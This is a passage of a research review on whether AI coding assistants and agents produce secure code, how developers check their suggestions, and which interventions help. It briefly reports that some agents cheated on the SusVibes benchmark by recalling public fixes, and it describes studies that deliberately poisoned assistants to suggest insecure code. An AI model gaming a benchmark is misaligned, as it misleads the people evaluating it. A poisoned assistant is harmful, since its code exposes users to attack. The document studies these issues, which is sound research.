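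Participants with Gemini showed little sign of false confidence, unlike those in the Codex experiment. They rated the security of their code only slightly higher than the control group rated its own, and their code also scored slightly higher. The study's main weakness is that participants worked remotely and the team could not verify which tools they used. The team excluded 30 people who reported using the wrong tool or none, including seven in the control group who had used AI.

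### Coding agents on real projects

In these experiments, people could still read and change the assistant's code, but someone who hands a whole task to a coding agent may not look at the code at all. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for this situation built from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A human developer had written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the vulnerability.

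Functional tests then checked whether the feature worked, and security tests, which came mostly from the original fix, checked whether the vulnerability was back. The benchmark's two scores are the share of all tasks with working code and the share of all tasks with code that both works and is secure.

Of the agents tested, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of all tasks securely, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. One task was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The agent's code gave the right answers, so it would pass an ordinary functional test. But when an account had no usable password, the code skipped the usual slow calculation and replied at once, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

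These agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. The team then tried two stronger prompts with one of the same agents. When the agent first had to list the likely weaknesses, its secure score rose to 14.5%, but its share of working code fell to 50.0%. When the prompt named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the secure score was 15.1% and the share of working code was 55.4%. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been fine stopped working.

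Newer agents produce working code and secure code more often. Endor Labs, a security company, runs a public leaderboard called the *AI Code Security Benchmark*, which uses a 200-task version of SusVibes. On this version, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 55.3% of tasks and secure code for 7.8%. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 reached 62.6% and 17.3%, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* By June, the best combination of agent and model was the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.5, at 84.9% and 24.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), another software vendor. Anthropic's Fable 5 had 59.8% and 19.0%.

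Agents seem to have gotten better at writing safe code, although Endor Labs concluded in March that they were not improving. About 14% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were also secure, compared with 28% for the best combination in June. That difference is much larger than the uncertainty of 2 to 3 percentage points that Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* gives for the scores. Still, most of the best combination's working solutions were vulnerable. The leading agents of late 2026 are newer than any of the agents in these results.

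Some agents also cheated. The fixes are public, so an agent may remember one from its training or find traces of it in the project's files. *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that cheating and some scoring errors had inflated the results of several newer models. After Endor Labs corrected the results, agents still produced working code much more often than secure code.

### What a fair comparison requires

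SusVibes cannot show whether agents write less secure code than people. Every task is one on which a human developer had already made a security mistake, so the human failure rate is 100% by design. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison because they don't recreate the situations in which developers introduced the vulnerabilities. Their own benchmark has 105 tasks in C and C++.

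In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) set out what a fair comparison would need. People and models should get the same instructions, and their code should run in the same environment. Researchers should match a model with people of comparable skill, such as students or senior developers. They should also check that code works before judging its security, and make sure nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

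Their trial run showed how hard this is. They gave 13 programming exercises to five OpenAI models, 60 times each, and 67% of the 3,900 attempts produced a correct result. The same instructions did not work equally well for people and models, since a model sometimes answered the puzzle instead of writing a program to solve it. The human solutions all worked, but most came from high-ranking entries on a public leaderboard, so they are weak evidence about ordinary developers. There were too few security warnings to compare the two groups. The warnings clustered more by exercise than by model, which suggests that the choice of exercises can decide the outcome of such a study.

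Assessing security only in working code can also bias a randomized experiment. In the Gemini study, 50 of the 53 people with the paid version produced a working solution, compared with 41 of the 53 with the free version. If paid Gemini helped weaker developers finish, the paid group's average security score includes them, while the free group's average leaves out similar developers who didn't finish. Counting secure, working solutions as a share of all participants, as SusVibes does with its tasks, avoids this problem.

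## How developers check AI suggestions and what makes them more careful

An insecure suggestion does no harm if the developer notices and rejects it, so security depends heavily on how developers check an assistant's suggestions. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer and colleagues, from Sascha Fahl's group at CISPA and several partner universities, interviewed 27 software professionals about this between July 2023 and March 2024. They also analysed 68 Reddit threads and 122 Reddit comments.

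The interviewees used assistants to write security-critical code, look for vulnerabilities and do threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. They often used an assistant in place of Google or Stack Overflow. They generally distrusted the answers and said they checked them much as they would check code written by a person. They were probably a careful group, since they had 14.6 years of experience on average, eight were security experts, and the team only accepted people who dealt with security at least sometimes. What they said in interviews may also differ from what they do on a busy day.

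### Stated distrust and actual checking

For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched 14 of them work. Most of the engineers rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and one compared the assistant to a slightly junior colleague whose work he has to review. For the observation, each engineer picked a task, such as adding a function that updates a user's profile, and did it with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

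None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just spent an interview talking about it. (One later passage in the paper puts the number at 12.) Only two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One of them noticed that the agent's profile function took the user's identity from the wrong place. In a made-up Python version, the first line is the mistake and the second is the fix:

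```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]   # whoever the sender claims to be

user_id = session["user_id"]        # whoever is logged in
```

The first line lets anyone edit anyone else's profile by sending a different number. The other engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer covered attacks that overload a server, which he had not thought of.

The stakes were low, since participants were unpaid and nobody would use the code. One participant said he would not have accepted the same result at work. The study therefore can't show how often such mistakes reach real products, but it shows that people who know about a risk may not mention it to the assistant.

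Coding agents may also ask developers for permission to run a command or read a file. Developers need to check these requests as well as the code, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant.

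Some of this may be reasonable. Respondents most often let through internet and other outside access (36%), and calibrated trust doesn't require a close look at every web search. The 21% who often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look are harder to defend. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported letting six of the seven types of action through without a close look more often than other respondents did.

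Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. These are correlations in a self-selected sample, so they don't show that reading diffs makes developers more careful. The team also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

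### What developers do with insecure suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers catch insecure suggestions from AI assistants. The researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years of programming experience, and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had an assistant that wrote code from a description in English, another had one that completed code as they typed, and the third had none. The researchers had manipulated both assistants to suggest insecure code and did not tell the participants.

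Everyone had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the internet address that belongs to a domain name. The team checked for four flaws. A fixed encryption key sits in the program's code, where anyone who sees the code can use it. A weak encryption mode turns identical blocks of data into identical output, so patterns stay visible. The team also looked for SQL injection and for command injection. Command injection lets an attacker slip an extra command into text that the program passes to the operating system. These are the shares of developers whose code had each flaw:

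| Flaw | Assistant writes from description | Assistant completes code | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the first group, 33 of the 34 flaws came straight from the assistant's suggestions. In the second group, 13 of 24 did, partly because most of these developers began with a web search and often pasted in complete code, which left the assistant little to suggest. The table measures whether professionals notice insecure code when they get it, and most did not. It can't show how much harm an ordinary assistant does, since an ordinary one isn't designed to mislead. Even without an assistant, the developers were bad at preventing SQL injection.

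Participants mainly checked whether the code worked. Overconfidence, which Perry and colleagues had found among Codex users, only partly explains this, because participants in all three groups had little confidence that they understood their encryption code and submitted it anyway. Security specialists did no better than other developers. Among participants with an assistant, none of the eight specialists used a safe encryption key, compared with two of the twelve others. One specialist explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding." Participants may have rushed because the tasks were unrelated to their jobs and paid $12.

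Oh and colleagues had also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. Only 12% often trusted code that an assistant wrote from a description, while 51% often or always trusted code completions. In the laboratory, participants accepted far more insecure code from the kind of assistant that survey respondents trusted less. The two samples were different, but general distrust evidently does little to protect people when they have a working answer in front of them.

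### Asking for secure password storage

Measures against this problem can aim to calibrate developers' trust in the assistant, so that they recognise and reject bad suggestions. They can also improve the code regardless of what developers believe about the assistant, as Certbot does for HTTPS certificates. The simplest measure researchers have tested, in their case on password storage, is telling developers that security is required, which works largely in the second way.

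A website should store passwords in a form that is useless to someone who steals the database. It therefore keeps a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Before hashing, it adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that two people with the same password get different hashes and an attacker can't look up common passwords in a ready-made table. The function should also be slow, because a thief can still guess passwords and test each guess. Here are a weak and a strong version in Java:

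```java
byte[] weak = MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA-256").digest(password.getBytes());

String strong = BCrypt.hashpw(password, BCrypt.gensalt());
```

SHA-256 is sound for other purposes, but it is very fast, and the first line uses it without a salt. BCrypt adds a salt and is slow by design. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) scored solutions from 0 to 7. The first line would get 2 points and the second 6, the score the team treats as the industry standard. A full score requires a function that also needs a lot of memory, which makes large-scale guessing more expensive. The scale is lenient in places, since a single fast round of SHA-256 with a good salt gets 5.

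The team ran two experiments in which participants built the registration function of a website. The team randomly gave participants either no special instruction or instructions to use an AI tool of their choice, to store passwords securely, or to do both. All participants could use AI, so the experiments compare the effects of the instructions rather than people with and without AI.

The first experiment, in 2023, involved 21 computer science students in a laboratory. None of the five students without instructions got the program to store anything. One of the six given only the security instruction did, as did three of the five told only to use AI and four of the five given both instructions. Those last four all hashed the passwords, scoring 2, 5, 5.5 and 6. Two of the students told only to use AI also hashed them, scoring 5 and 7, though the one who scored 5 took the code from a blog post.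 The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but AI seems to have helped students mainly by getting their programs to run at all.

The recordings are more informative than the scores. Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust security advice from AI, but only two checked each piece of code before using it. ChatGPT recommended BCrypt, among other things, to one student who had no security instruction, and the student adopted everything except BCrypt. Another student, who had both instructions, was not familiar with salts but scored 6 after copying a BCrypt solution from ChatGPT. The instructions led this student to ask the right question, and the answer happened to be good, so the code was secure even though the student could not judge it.

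In 2024 the team repeated the experiment online with 80 freelancers, 20 in each group. When someone handed in passwords with no protection at all, the researchers asked for a secure version, so many participants have both a first and a final score:

| Instruction | Average first score | First solutions with 6 points or more | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 3.4 |
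| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 of 20 | 3.9 |

On first submissions, the two groups given a security instruction did significantly better than the two groups without one. This is the best evidence for any of the measures discussed here, because the team assigned the instructions at random and calculated the necessary sample size in advance. Telling people to use AI did not help by itself. Even with a security instruction, only about half of participants met the industry standard on their first attempt.

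Asking again afterwards also worked. 35 of the 41 freelancers who got the follow-up request submitted a new version. Most of the six who refused believed that their passwords were already safe because they had stored them in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The group without instructions ended with the highest average, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers only followed up on completely unprotected passwords. People who had chosen a weak hash at first never had to improve it.

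Yardim and colleagues also conclude that using AI improved security when people had the right instructions. In the group instructed on both AI use and security, the 13 freelancers who reported using AI scored significantly higher than the seven who did not. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, and six had also ignored the security instruction, at least at first, so they may have scored lower because they were less attentive. The team also credits AI for the higher scores compared with a similar study of freelancers from before such tools were common. However, three of the four people who reached the industry standard without any instruction used no AI, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement.

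ChatGPT and its competitors have changed a great deal since 2024. If an assistant now uses BCrypt by default, a security instruction makes less difference to password storage. It would still matter for requirements an assistant can't infer.

### Warnings, guidelines and training

One direct way to try to calibrate developers' trust in an AI suggestion is to show a warning with it. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested warnings, security prompts and written guidelines on password storage with 76 freelancers. In three of the four conditions, participants worked with a manipulated imitation of ChatGPT that suggested MD5, an outdated hash function that is much too fast to protect passwords.

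All three measures made participants more aware of security. According to Bappy and colleagues, the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the people warned about the assistant's insecure advice still accepted a weak solution and mistakenly thought it was secure, often with confidence. This figure alone doesn't show how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many people accept the same advice without one, but it does show that a warning isn't always enough. A developer who doesn't know why MD5 is unsuitable may read the warning, see that the code hashes the password and conclude that it is fine. A guideline that names an acceptable function at least tells that developer what to use instead.

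Training could supply the missing knowledge. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (2026), Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues had twelve developers build parts of a user-management system in Java with GPT-5.2, once before and once after a training course. The course taught them where in a system different security problems arise and how to write prompts that state the security requirements, such as who may access what and how the program should handle invalid input.

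Two of the researchers reviewed all the code and found 162 weaknesses before the training and 111 after it. Critical ones fell from 24 to 5. With weaknesses weighted by severity, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse (p = 0.0059). The results varied by type of problem:

| Type of weakness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Login, password rules and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
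| Access to other people's data and functions | 30 | 14 |
| Secrets, sensitive data and cryptography | 16 | 15 |
| Sessions and trust in the browser | 8 | 8 |
| Resistance to overload and abuse | 13 | 15 |

The course had emphasised the two types that improved most, and both are easy to state in a prompt as clear requirements, such as "Only the owner may open this document". Cryptography depends more on technical details and the framework's default settings, and the training made almost no difference there.

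It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the training. Everyone made the untrained attempt first, and no control group made two attempts without the course, so some of the gain may come from practice. The team swapped two sets of tasks between participants, so an easier second set can't explain the gain. The reviewers were also study authors, and a single session can't show whether the effect lasts. Because the course combined security lessons with a method for writing prompts, the results don't show which part helped. If the prompting method was mainly responsible, the training worked like the security instruction in the password experiments, and developers may have become no better at spotting a bad answer.

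Secure defaults require even less effort from developers. In the study by Oh and colleagues, eight of the ten people without an assistant avoided command injection without thinking about it. The Python function they used is safe unless the developer switches on a particular option, and they left it off. In the password experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT first recommended BCrypt to two students, but they couldn't get the extra library to work. Both asked for a solution without it, received SHA-256 and used that. A project that already included BCrypt would have removed the obstacle, although Yardim and colleagues did not test this.
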